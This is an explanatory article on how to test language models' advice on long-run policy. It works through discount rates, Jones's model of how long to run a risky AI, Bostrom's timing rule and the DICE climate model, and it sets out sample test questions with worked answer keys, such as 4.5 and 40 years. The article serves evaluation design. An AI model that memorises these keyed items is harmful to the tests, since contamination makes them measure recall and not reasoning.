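# Evaluating language models' assessments of long-run policy trade-offs against reference models

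## Long-run policy trade-offs and which parts of them can be checked

A long-run policy trade-off is a choice whose costs and benefits fall decades or centuries apart. Examples include building flood defences, cutting carbon emissions and burying nuclear waste. Either the costs or the benefits may come first. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021), a review of how governments weigh distant costs and benefits, cites the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, which supplies about 5% of South Africa's electricity today and produces spent fuel with a half-life of roughly 160,000 years. Carbon dioxide's effects are shorter-lived, but a century after a pulse of emissions, the warming it causes is still about 80% of its peak.

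People, including some who hold high office, now put such questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he used these tools "quite often. If for nothing else than for a second opinion" (Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025). In December 2025 Donald Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. The United States captured Maduro a month later, there were celebrations, and Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious, according to a Time magazine report reproduced in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). Democratic lawmakers have since questioned the president's reported reliance on a chatbot, warning that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated (Digital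 Journal, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026).

A single correct forecast is weak evidence of an adviser's skill, and for a policy whose benefits arrive in 2126, even that evidence will come too late to use. In *$25k Contest*, which announced a competition for better tests of strategic advice, the newsletter ChinaTalk complained that the field had "no vocabulary, much less an eval suite". Economic trade-offs are easier to assess because economists have a standard arithmetic for comparing costs and benefits at different dates, although only parts of it have right answers.

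### The discounting formula

To compare sums at different dates, economists convert each one to its present value. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits shrink when set beside present ones. At 5%, $100 due in a year is worth $95.24 now. For public decisions the usual formula for r is

r = δ + ηg

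Economists call it the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Others later derived the formula from his work. Some authors write ρ for δ, and the UK Treasury writes μ for η.

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. With no economic growth and δ at 1.5%, the wellbeing of a person living 50 years from now counts for about half as much as ours, according to an article from the Cato Institute. It would count equally if δ were zero.

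The growth rate of consumption per head is g. If g is positive, people in the future will be richer than people now, and an extra dollar will do less for them. How much less depends on the curvature, η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. A person with twice the consumption gets half as much value from an extra dollar if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2. Millner and Heal offer a way to test one's intuition about η. In their example, a government moves a dollar from one person to another who has half as much, and some of the dollar is lost in the transfer. Someone who would accept a loss of at most 25% holds an η of about 0.4, and someone who would accept a loss of at most 75% holds an η of 2.

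The formula follows from these definitions. If consumption grows at rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt) times what it is today, and with constant curvature an extra dollar adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would now. Pure time preference multiplies that by e^(−δt). The product, e^(−(δ + ηg)t), shrinks at a rate of δ + ηg a year. This is a continuous rate, while the figures below compound once a year, as governments do, but the difference is small at low rates. If growth is uncertain, a further term lowers the rate, because an extra dollar is worth more if the future turns out poor. Millner and Heal derive this term, in the simplest case, as half of η² times the variance of growth.

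The British Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, long used δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2% in the formula and added one percentage point for the risk of catastrophe, which makes 3.5%. In June 2026 Freeman and Groom, in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended lowering g to 1.5%, raising η to 1.25 and subtracting half a point for rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. They compared this with bond yields, a survey and international guidelines, settled on 2%, and added one point for the risk in a typical project. The government adopted the resulting headline rate of 3% that November, according to the University of York (2026).

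### A policy whose verdict flips

The choice of discount rate alone can decide whether a long-run policy is worth its cost. A policy that costs $100,000 now and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years is worthwhile at a discount rate of 2%, because the benefit is worth about $138,000 today. At 5%, the benefit is worth about $7,600 today, so the policy wastes more than 90% of its cost.

The rate at which the verdict turns is easy to find. Set the present value equal to the cost:

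1,000,000 / (1 + r)^100 = 100,000

so (1 + r)^100 = 10, and r = 10^(1/100) − 1, or about 2.33%. Below that rate the policy passes, and above it the policy fails.

Whether to adopt the policy therefore can't be decided without choosing a discount rate, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about the right one. But anyone with a calculator can check the discount rate at which the policy breaks even. A question about that rate is a conditional question, meaning one that either states the disputed values in advance or asks where the verdict changes. A test can include many conditional questions about the same policy. For instance, with η fixed at 1, the policy passes whenever δ and g add up to less than 2.33%, so another question could be about that boundary.

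Argumentation theory has a related distinction. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sorts the claims people defend in online discussions into propositions of fact, value and policy. It describes only the propositions of fact as ones that evidence, data or logic could in principle settle. A claim about the break-even rate is a proposition of fact, whereas "We should do it" is a proposition of policy that usually includes claims about both facts and values.

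An institution can also settle the question by prescribing a discount rate. Freeman and Groom want the Green Book to state a single rate for any given risk and maturity, and to stop testing alternatives. Their schedule for ordinary projects is 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. On that schedule, the $1 million has a present value of about $78,000, and the policy fails. They recommend lower rates, starting at 1.5%, for projects that work as insurance for society, such as preparing for pandemics. If the policy belongs in that class, the benefit is worth about $339,000 and the policy passes easily. Whether it passes under this schedule can therefore be checked once someone has decided which class it belongs to.

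Conditional questions alone don't test the advice people actually receive. A minister is more likely to ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a policy than to ask for its break-even discount rate. A language model that can calculate that rate on request may still answer with a flat yes, without mentioning the discount rate it assumed. A test of such advice must therefore include open questions too, and mark whether each answer states the condition it depends on.

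### Why a language model and a reference model may disagree

A reference model is an explicit quantitative model, such as an economic or climate model, whose output serves as the standard of comparison. Suppose a reference model uses δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 1.5%, so its discount rate is δ + ηg = 2%, and its output favours the policy. If a language model recommends against the policy, the disagreement could come from a calculation error, different factual assumptions or different values.

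| What the language model did differently | Rate | Benefit today | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as the reference model) | 2% | $138,000 | Approve |
| Misplaced a decimal point | 2% | $13,800 | Reject |
| Expected growth of 2.5% instead of 1.5% | 3% | $52,000 | Reject |
| Set pure time preference at 1.5% instead of 0.5% | 3% | $52,000 | Reject |

A test that records only "approve" or "reject" would mark all three departures equally wrong. Asking for the present value reveals the decimal error, but the last two rows still look identical. The tester can distinguish them only by seeing the assumptions, or by fixing one of them in the question and asking again.

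The decimal slip is plainly fair game. Given the inputs there is one right output, and no view about future generations excuses missing it.

Factual assumptions are harder to check. Some forecasts of growth over the next century are better than others, but nobody knows yet what growth will be. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range for British growth of 1% to 1.75% a year. With their δ of 0.5% and η of 1.25, and no deduction for rare disasters, that range alone moves the discount rate from 1.75% to about 2.69%. The benefit falls from $176,000 to $70,500, so the policy passes at the low end of the range and fails at the high end, even though the value judgements are the same. With the deduction, the policy passes at both ends, so the verdict also depends on a factual judgement about disasters. A grader could fairly mark a language model down for assuming growth of 5% a head for a century,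 but not for assuming 1.2%.

The reference model may also be wrong. The 2% growth figure in the old Green Book formula was the average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom judged it out of date. A language model that used 1.5% before the official standard changed would have departed from that standard but been closer to the view that replaced it. The safest rule is to penalise a factual difference only when the fact was given in the question, or when the evidence is strong enough that specialists would not defend the alternative.

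A language model should not lose marks merely for a difference over values. In a 2017 passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the US National Academies said that growth can be observed after the event, while pure time preference and curvature (η) "require an ethical judgment". Curvature is slightly harder to classify, because researchers also estimate it from the risks people take and from income tax schedules. But a tax schedule is evidence of how much inequality a country has tolerated, and whether a government should apply the same attitude to people a century from now is a separate question. Where a test does not state η, it is better to treat it as a value judgment.

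A score can still penalise how a language model handles values. The model makes an error if it uses a δ of 1.5% without saying so when the user asked for zero, or if it presents one contested rate as the settled view of economists.

Agreement between a language model and a reference model needs the same care, because similar discount rates can rest on very different values, and the two models may then disagree on the next case. Millner and Heal note that the economist Christian Gollier's preferred figures are δ = 0 and η = 2, which give a rate of 3.6% with growth of 2% and an allowance for uncertainty. They compare this with the old British rate of 3.5%, which on their reading came from δ = 1.5% (including the catastrophe allowance) and η = 1. The two rates would nearly always give the same verdict on an ordinary project. But if growth stopped, and uncertainty were left aside, Gollier's rate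 would fall to zero and the British rate to 1.5%. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years would then be worth $1 million today on Gollier's values and about $226,000 on the British ones.

### Standards of comparison and terms for scoring

A test that marks answers right or wrong needs an answer key, which can come from several sources. One is a reference model, which calculates the answers. Among the best known are integrated assessment models such as DICE, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Economists use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Official American estimates have ranged from $7 or less to $190, and much of the spread comes from the discount rate. A simulator lets the language model make decisions in an artificial economy and records how that economy performs. An expert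 panel provides specialists' answers and the spread among them. The key can also come from the measured effects of policies that governments have tried. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) built a test from published findings of this kind and reports that language models fail systematically on the counter-intuitive ones.

A consistency test checks whether a language model's answers change when they should and stay the same when they shouldn't change, so it can be used without knowing the correct answers. If both the cost and the benefit of the example policy double, the break-even rate should remain 2.33%. If the wait doubles to 200 years, the rate should fall to about 1.16%. A model that fails either check has made an error, regardless of its values.

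Welfare loss measures how much worse the recommended policy does than the best policy when both are run through the same reference model. It distinguishes small errors from large ones, which marking answers right or wrong does not. With a discount rate of 2%, advice to reject the example policy loses about $38,000. At 2.3% it loses about $2,900, since the policy is close to break-even, and at 3% it loses nothing, because rejection is correct. The measure therefore depends on the values built into the reference model, and a large welfare loss need not mean poor reasoning.

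Researchers can also work backwards from the language model's advice to its implied preferences, the values that would make that advice optimal. Suppose the model recommends paying $100,000 to prevent the $1 million of damage, but not $150,000. Its implied discount rate is then between 1.92% and 2.33%. If η is 1 and growth is 1.5%, its δ is between about 0.4% and 0.8%. With a different growth forecast, the same two answers would imply a different δ, so any estimate of δ depends on assumptions about the other values behind the model's advice.

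"Calibration" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Parameter calibration means choosing the numbers in a reference model so that it fits data or judgement, as Freeman and Groom did when they set growth at 1.5%. Confidence calibration is how closely a language model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence calibration applies only to questions that have a right answer.

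Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a language model's training data. ChinaTalk raises the problem for historical cases, since a language model asked to advise on the Cuban Missile Crisis has been trained on accounts of how it ended. The problem also affects economic examples. The Cato Institute's article works through a case with the same proportions as the one here, $10 trillion now against $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, and says that the verdict changes between discount rates of 2% and 3%. A language model could repeat that without calculating anything. Changing the numbers is an easy defence. With a cost of $150,000 and a wait of 80 years, the break-even rate for preventing $1 million of damage becomes 2.40%.

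## How long to run a dangerous technology: a test question solved by hand

The $100,000 policy example had one disputed number, the discount rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a harder question that can still be solved with a calculator, which is how long a society should run AI if it might make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. Jones built a small reference model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and published a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. The best answer is 40 years or 4.5 years, depending on one parameter, curvature (η), and economists use both values that give these answers.

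### The stopping rule

While AI runs, consumption per person grows at g = 10% a year and humanity faces an extinction risk of h = 1% a year. (Jones writes δ for this risk and γ for curvature.) When AI stops, the growth and the risk stop too, and the survivors keep the consumption they have reached. The society chooses T, the number of years to run AI.

Set today's consumption at 1. After T years it is e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−hT). If u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year at consumption c, and death counts as zero, expected welfare is

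W(T) = e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT))

Population size and the rate of pure time preference would only multiply this expression by a constant, so neither affects the best T. This is convenient for a tester, because the dispute over pure time preference no longer matters and only the one over curvature remains.

Consider one more year of AI. It costs a chance h of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption of g × c, each unit of which adds u′(c) to welfare. Carrying on is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the loss, so the society should stop when h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

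u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and annual consumption is around $40,000 per person. The right side is 10, so AI should run until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

If η = 1, the welfare function is u = 6 + ln c. Since c × u′(c) equals 1, the value of a year of life is u. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, when consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

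If η = 2, the function is u = 7 − 1/c, with the 7 chosen so that a year of life is again worth 6 today. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise in consumption of only 57%. That takes about 4.5 years, during which the chance of extinction is 4%.

The answers differ so much because welfare has an upper limit in the second case but not in the first. With η = 2, even unlimited consumption would raise welfare only from 6 to 7, which would not justify a total risk above one in seven.

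The answer also depends on the starting level of consumption. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. With η = 2, a society with half of today's American consumption would run AI for about 11.5 years.

### Scoring the wrong answers

Welfare loss can be read off W(T). The table gives expected welfare for five possible answers, with h at 1%.

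| Years of AI | Welfare if η = 1 | Welfare if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never start) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 6.17 | **6.08** |
| 10 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 40 | **6.70** | 4.68 |
| 100 | 5.89 | 2.58 |

If η = 2, a language model that recommends running the technology for 40 years loses 1.40 against the best plan and does worse than one that recommends never starting. Because death counts as zero, this loss is equivalent to following the best plan and adding a 23% chance that everyone dies. The opposite mistake, stopping after 4.5 years if η = 1, leads to a smaller loss of a little over 0.5, equivalent to an added extinction risk of 8%.

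With η = 2, "never start" and "40 years" are both wrong, but the second loses about 17 times as much as the first.

Welfare loss is a poor check on a language model's arithmetic because expected welfare is nearly flat around its peak. An answer of ten years is more than double the correct 4.5, yet it lowers expected welfare by only about 0.08. To test whether the language model can do the calculation, a tester should ask for T and mark that number within a stated tolerance.

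### Changing the risk

With η = 1 the stopping rule reduces to

T = 1/h − 6/g

At a yearly risk of 1%, this is 100 − 60 = 40 years. At 2% it is 50 − 60, which is negative, so AI should never be run. At 0.5% it is 140 years, by which time consumption would be 1.2 million times today's and the chance of extinction about 50%. The 140-year answer follows from the assumptions, though it may reflect the choice of η = 1 more than the properties of AI.

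Jones calls his risk figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and adds that the real uncertainty surely covers both, so an answer key can treat 1% only as an assumption.

AI is worth starting only if g/h exceeds the starting value of 6, which means a yearly risk below 1.67%. This threshold is the same for any curvature η of 1 or more, so it is the equivalent here of the break-even discount rate.

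### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second reference model, society instead either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all the risk comes at once, on adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting.

The η = 2 case can be solved by hand. Welfare per person alive today is 7/d − 1/(d + g), where d is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1%, and adding a death rate of 1% makes d 2%.

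- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.
- With AI, 10% growth and half the mortality, so that d is 1.5%: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458. The cut-off is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

Jones also tries a singularity, meaning an immediate jump to unlimited consumption.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
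|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With η at 2 or 3, halving mortality strengthens the case for AI far more than unlimited consumption does. Extra years of life don't run into the ceiling on welfare, and Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. Part of the effect comes from his summing welfare over everyone alive, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, which counts as better. Someone who rejects that view of population would reach a lower cut-off without making a mistake.

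Longer lives also reverse the effect of pure time preference. In the singularity case with η = 2, lowering Jones's net 1% to −0.45% gives the future more weight. If AI doesn't change mortality, the cut-off then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what society values. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the benefit of longer lives also lies mostly in the future. A grader therefore can't assume that an adviser who cares more about future generations should accept less risk.

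*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. In the limiting case of no discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, while one that ends in extinction has finite value, however fast growth was before then. With positive discounting, early gains from growth can outweigh even certain extinction later.

### Later models of the same choice

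In Jones's first reference model, consumption stops growing once AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look like a large loss. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spread the risk over time. The best length of time to run AI then fell from 37 years to 15 in the case that changed most, where curvature was close to 1, and in another case AI was no longer worth starting.

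This version can also be solved by hand when η is exactly 1. AI now adds 8 points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys the ordinary growth that would have followed. The best period becomes 20 − 0.2/δ years, where δ is pure time preference. That is 15 years if δ is 4%, 10 years if it is 2% and zero if it is 1%. So a question that mentions background growth has to state δ, although the original question could leave it out.

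In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead counts only the welfare of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could permanently cut mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch at once or never, launching lengthens expected life as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which allows a risk of up to 97%.

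Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. His formula amounts to a rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% then justifies a wait of about eight months, and one of 50% a wait of 9.4 years. Pure time preference of 3% lengthens the second wait to 11.3 years, so impatience favours caution here, for the same reason as in Jones's case with lower mortality.

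In further versions Bostrom supposes that safety research goes fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret programmes. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the difference between Bostrom's figures and Jones's comes from two assumptions, that people would live 1,400 years and that future generations are left out of the count.

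Two other papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the planner knows the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay, without knowing how productive safety research will be. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the final system's risk by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety research and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The deadline is 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. When research is just productive enough for a policy of safety research first and development afterwards to work, that policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed. The inputs are forecasters' judgements, not measurements.

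*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. It proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee however the firm learns. In such a setting, the best advice is a rule for responding to evidence, so a language model that replies with a fixed number of years gives an incomplete answer.

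### Writing the question

For Jones's first reference model, a conditional question could read:

> While a technology runs, it makes consumption per person grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year and carries a constant risk, at a rate of 1% a year, of ending all human life. When it stops, growth and risk stop for good, and survivors keep the consumption they have reached. It can run only once, starting now, and nothing can make it safer. Today's consumption is 1, and death counts as 0. How many years of running give the highest expected welfare if a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c, and how many if it is worth 6 + ln c? In each case, what is the highest yearly risk at which starting is worthwhile?

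The answers are 4.5 years, 40 years, and 1.67% in both cases. The question deliberately leaves out AI because a language model may have picked up a stock position on AI risk in training. If the model's answers change when the word "AI" is added back, something other than the arithmetic is affecting them.

The sentence about safety rules out the sensible reply of making the technology safer first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that the usual American value of a life, about $10 million, implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. Without that sentence, a language model that recommended spending on safety might be giving better advice than the answer key.

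The published figures of 40 and 4.5 years could be in the training data, so the question's numbers should change too. With growth of 12%, a risk of 1.5% and a starting value of 5, the formulas become 5 + ln c and 6 − 1/c, and the answers are 25 years and 3.4 years. Another variant doubles both growth and risk, which should halve the best period and leave final consumption and the total chance of extinction unchanged.

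The tester should also recompute the answer key instead of copying it. Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind his table of optimal pauses had found local optima instead of the best ones. The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has an error. For safety progress of 1% a year, its table gives a wait of 14.3 years at starting risks of both 80% and 95%, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years at 95%.

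An open version of the question would state only the growth and the risk and ask what a government should do, so no single number of years would be correct. A grader can still check whether the answer says that the choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and whether the recommendation fits the answer's stated assumptions. The recommendation also implies a preference. For example, in Jones's first reference model with a starting value of 6, running AI for ten years is optimal only if η is about 1.38.

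No published study appears to have asked language models to make this choice. The closest is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls.

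A probability of this kind is only one input to Jones's problem. If the one-time risk of extinction in his second reference model is 10% and η is 2, society should refuse AI that only speeds up growth, because the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. It should accept a 10% risk if AI also halves mortality, or if η is close to 1.

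## Climate policy judged by an integrated assessment model

Jones's question about AI involved one decision and a few numbers. Climate policy needs a larger reference model because a tonne of carbon dioxide does its damage slowly, through the atmosphere, the oceans and the economy. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. DICE treats the world as one economy run by one planner. Economists use it to calculate a carbon price, meaning a charge on each tonne emitted, and a social cost of carbon.

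Specialists defend different versions of the calculation, and these give answers that differ by more than a factor of ten. A tester who puts either number in an answer key therefore has to know where it comes from before marking a response wrong.

### How DICE works

The equations here come from DICE-2023. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) lists them with their numerical values.

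World output is A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital, L is population and A is productivity. Whatever people don't consume becomes investment, which adds to capital in the next period. Population levels off near 10.8 billion.

In 2020 industry emitted 0.291 kg of CO2 per dollar of output. Without climate policy, this ratio at first falls by 1.5% a year. DICE-2023 adds emissions from land use and from other gases such as methane, then multiplies the total by 1 − μ, where μ is the share that policy removes. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policies remove about 5% of emissions.

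The share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air grows as the oceans and forests fill with carbon. In a cited comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remained in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Doubling atmospheric carbon eventually warms the surface by 3°C. About 1.7°C of this warming arrives mostly within a decade, and the other 1.3°C takes centuries.

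Warming of T°C reduces output by a fraction 0.003467 × T², which is 1.4% at 2°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C.

Cutting emissions costs output too. In 2020, removing a fraction μ of emissions costs a share 0.109 × μ^2.6 of world output, so removing half costs 1.8% and removing all costs 10.9%. The second half is five times as expensive as the first. Cheaper technology brings the cost of removing all emissions down to 2.7% of output by 2100.

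The planner chooses investment and μ in each five-year period to maximize total discounted welfare. Pure time preference (δ) is 1% and curvature (η) is 1.5. Under DICE-2023's growth projections, the discount rate starts at 4.5% in 2020 and falls to 3.4% by 2100.

### From the planner's choice to a price

A firm facing a carbon price cuts emissions until removing one more tonne would cost as much as paying the charge. Applied to the abatement cost above, this gives

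carbon price = P × μ^1.6

where P is the backstop price, at which clean technology replaces fossil fuels entirely. Barrage and Nordhaus put P at $515 in 2050, after a fall of 1% a year from 2020, which implies about $695 in 2020. As a check, a 5% cut then corresponds to a price of about $6, and $6 is the average price they give for current policy.

To find the social cost of carbon, one adds a tonne of emissions to a single year, runs DICE again and converts the lost welfare into dollars of consumption in that year. A rough version needs only a calculator. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If warming is already 2°C, a further degree costs output at a rate of 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or 1.39%. World output is about $133 trillion, so one tonne does about 83 cents of damage a year. Suppose that output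 grows by 2% a year and the damage grows with it. The present value of the whole stream is then

0.83 / (r − 0.02)

In DICE the best policy sets the carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon, so the second number gives the third.

| Discount rate (r) | Social cost of carbon | Best cut in 2020 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28 | 13% |
| 4% | $42 | 17% |
| 3% | $83 | 26% |
| 2.5% | $166 | 41% |

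The discount rate matters so much in this formula because the damage grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it. A small change in r therefore causes a large proportional change in the gap between r and the growth rate. If r is 2% or lower, the sum is infinite. DICE avoids this because growth slows over time.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) notes that the carbon price equals the social cost of carbon only when the emissions cut isn't at a limit. If a version of DICE restricts how fast emissions can be cut and the planner wants to cut them faster, a tonne of emissions does more damage than the carbon price indicates. A language model that treats the two terms as synonyms will usually still answer correctly, so a good question would test a case where the two values differ.

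### Questions to ask

The easiest questions are about the direction of an effect, such as whether the social cost of carbon rises with the damage coefficient (it does) or with δ (it falls). Almost any language model trained on economics should answer these correctly, so a useful test needs cases where intuition fails. Cai describes one from a version of DICE with tipping points, which are irreversible shifts such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Before the shift, the risk of it raises the social cost of carbon. Once the shift has happened, the social cost of carbon drops at once, although most of the damage is still to come, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that damage. If the shift makes others more likely, however, the social cost of carbon can jump instead, so the question must specify whether it does.

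Ranking questions test whether a language model can identify which policy does better. Barrage and Nordhaus compare a policy that maximises welfare, and lets warming exceed 2°C, with one that maximises welfare while keeping warming below 2°C. The second can't score higher in DICE, whatever the parameters, because the first is the best of all available policies, including those that stay below 2°C. A language model may rank the 2°C policy higher because of disasters that DICE omits. That position is reasonable, but the answer is wrong if the question specified DICE's own welfare measure.

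Questions about the size of an effect can use the price formula. In 2050, for example, a carbon price of $100 should cut emissions by 36%. Doubling the price to $200 raises the cut to only 55%.

A tester can also ask break-even questions. Suppose a factory can remove a tonne of CO2 for $100. By the rough formula above, this is worthwhile if the discount rate r is below 2.83%. The tester can instead fix the discount rate and ask how large the damage coefficient must be for the project to be worthwhile. At 4%, it would have to be about 2.4 times DICE's.

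All of these questions are conditional, so their answers are as reliable as the arithmetic, unlike the answer to an unconditional question such as "What is the social cost of carbon?"

### The official American numbers

The US government has revised its estimate of the social cost of carbon several times. The Obama administration's central estimate was about $42 a tonne. The first Trump administration cut it to $7 or less, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and by adding a discount rate of 7%. The Biden administration counted global damage again and set an interim value of $51. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised the figure to $190, using a near-term discount rate of 2% and newer research on climate and damage.

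In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the earlier values and withdrew its work. In a memorandum that May, the White House told agencies to leave the dollar cost of greenhouse gases out of their analyses unless a law requires them to include it.

Little of the fall from $42 to $7 came from new evidence about the climate. Whether an American agency should count damage from a flood in Bangladesh, for example, is a question of values. The rise to $190 reflects both values and evidence. It drew on the same line of research as *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022), which updated the projections of population and economic growth, the climate component, the damage estimates and the discounting together. The paper's mean estimate was $185 at a near-term discount rate of 2%, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413.

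### Combining the literature with its authors' opinions

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median was $39 a tonne, but a few very large estimates raised the mean to $132.

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon can't be treated as a probability distribution, because researchers often start from DICE, change one or two features and report the result, so the standard assumptions recur. In May 2022, Moore and colleagues wrote to 176 researchers who had published in this literature to find out how their beliefs differed from it. Sixty-eight gave at least partial answers, and 48 completed the questions. On average, those 48 guessed that the literature's mean was $60 and put the true figure at $142. When they divided the $82 gap among its causes,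 the largest were the damage function ($16), the difficulty of replacing nature with consumer goods ($13) and pure time preference ($9). Adaptation narrowed the gap by $5.

The researchers also asked which structural features make an estimate better. The responses implied that each of nine features, such as tipping points or lasting damage to growth, should appear with a probability of 58% to 69%. In the literature, these features appeared 2% to 23% of the time. The published estimates used an average discount rate of 3.4%, compared with 2.3% in an earlier survey of economists.

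Moore and colleagues then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict each estimate from 31 features of its study. Each tree splits the published estimates into small groups of similar ones, using questions such as "Is the discount rate below 2.24%?" The researchers drew about 1,800 combinations of features at the frequencies the experts favoured and collected the matching groups. In the published paper, the resulting synthetic distribution has a median of $185, a mean of $283 ($284 in the working paper's abstract) and a 5–95% range of $32 to $874.

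This is the most complete answer available to the unconditional question, but it makes a poor answer key. The upper end of the range is 27 times the lower end, so a language model's estimate could be $50 or $500 and still fall within it. The synthetic mean is also twice the experts' own best estimate. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts' underestimating the literature, whose mean was $132, not the $60 they estimated. The method also can't supply combinations of features that nobody has published, and the 48 people who finished the survey may have different views from the 128 who didn't.

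The study is more useful for showing where disagreement comes from. Discounting explains 25% of the variation that Moore and colleagues could account for, and damage function parameters explain 6%. Most of the rest comes from the structure of the reference models. Stating δ, η and growth in a test question therefore removes the main dispute over values but leaves much disagreement over how the world works.

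### Errors inside the reference model

Some of that disagreement is about physics. Cai reports that Folini and colleagues compared the climate part of DICE-2016 with detailed climate models and found it badly calibrated. DICE-2023 has a new carbon cycle, adapted from a simple climate model called FaIR. Barrage and Nordhaus say the new carbon cycle follows past carbon dioxide concentrations closely but does poorly on very large pulses of emissions.

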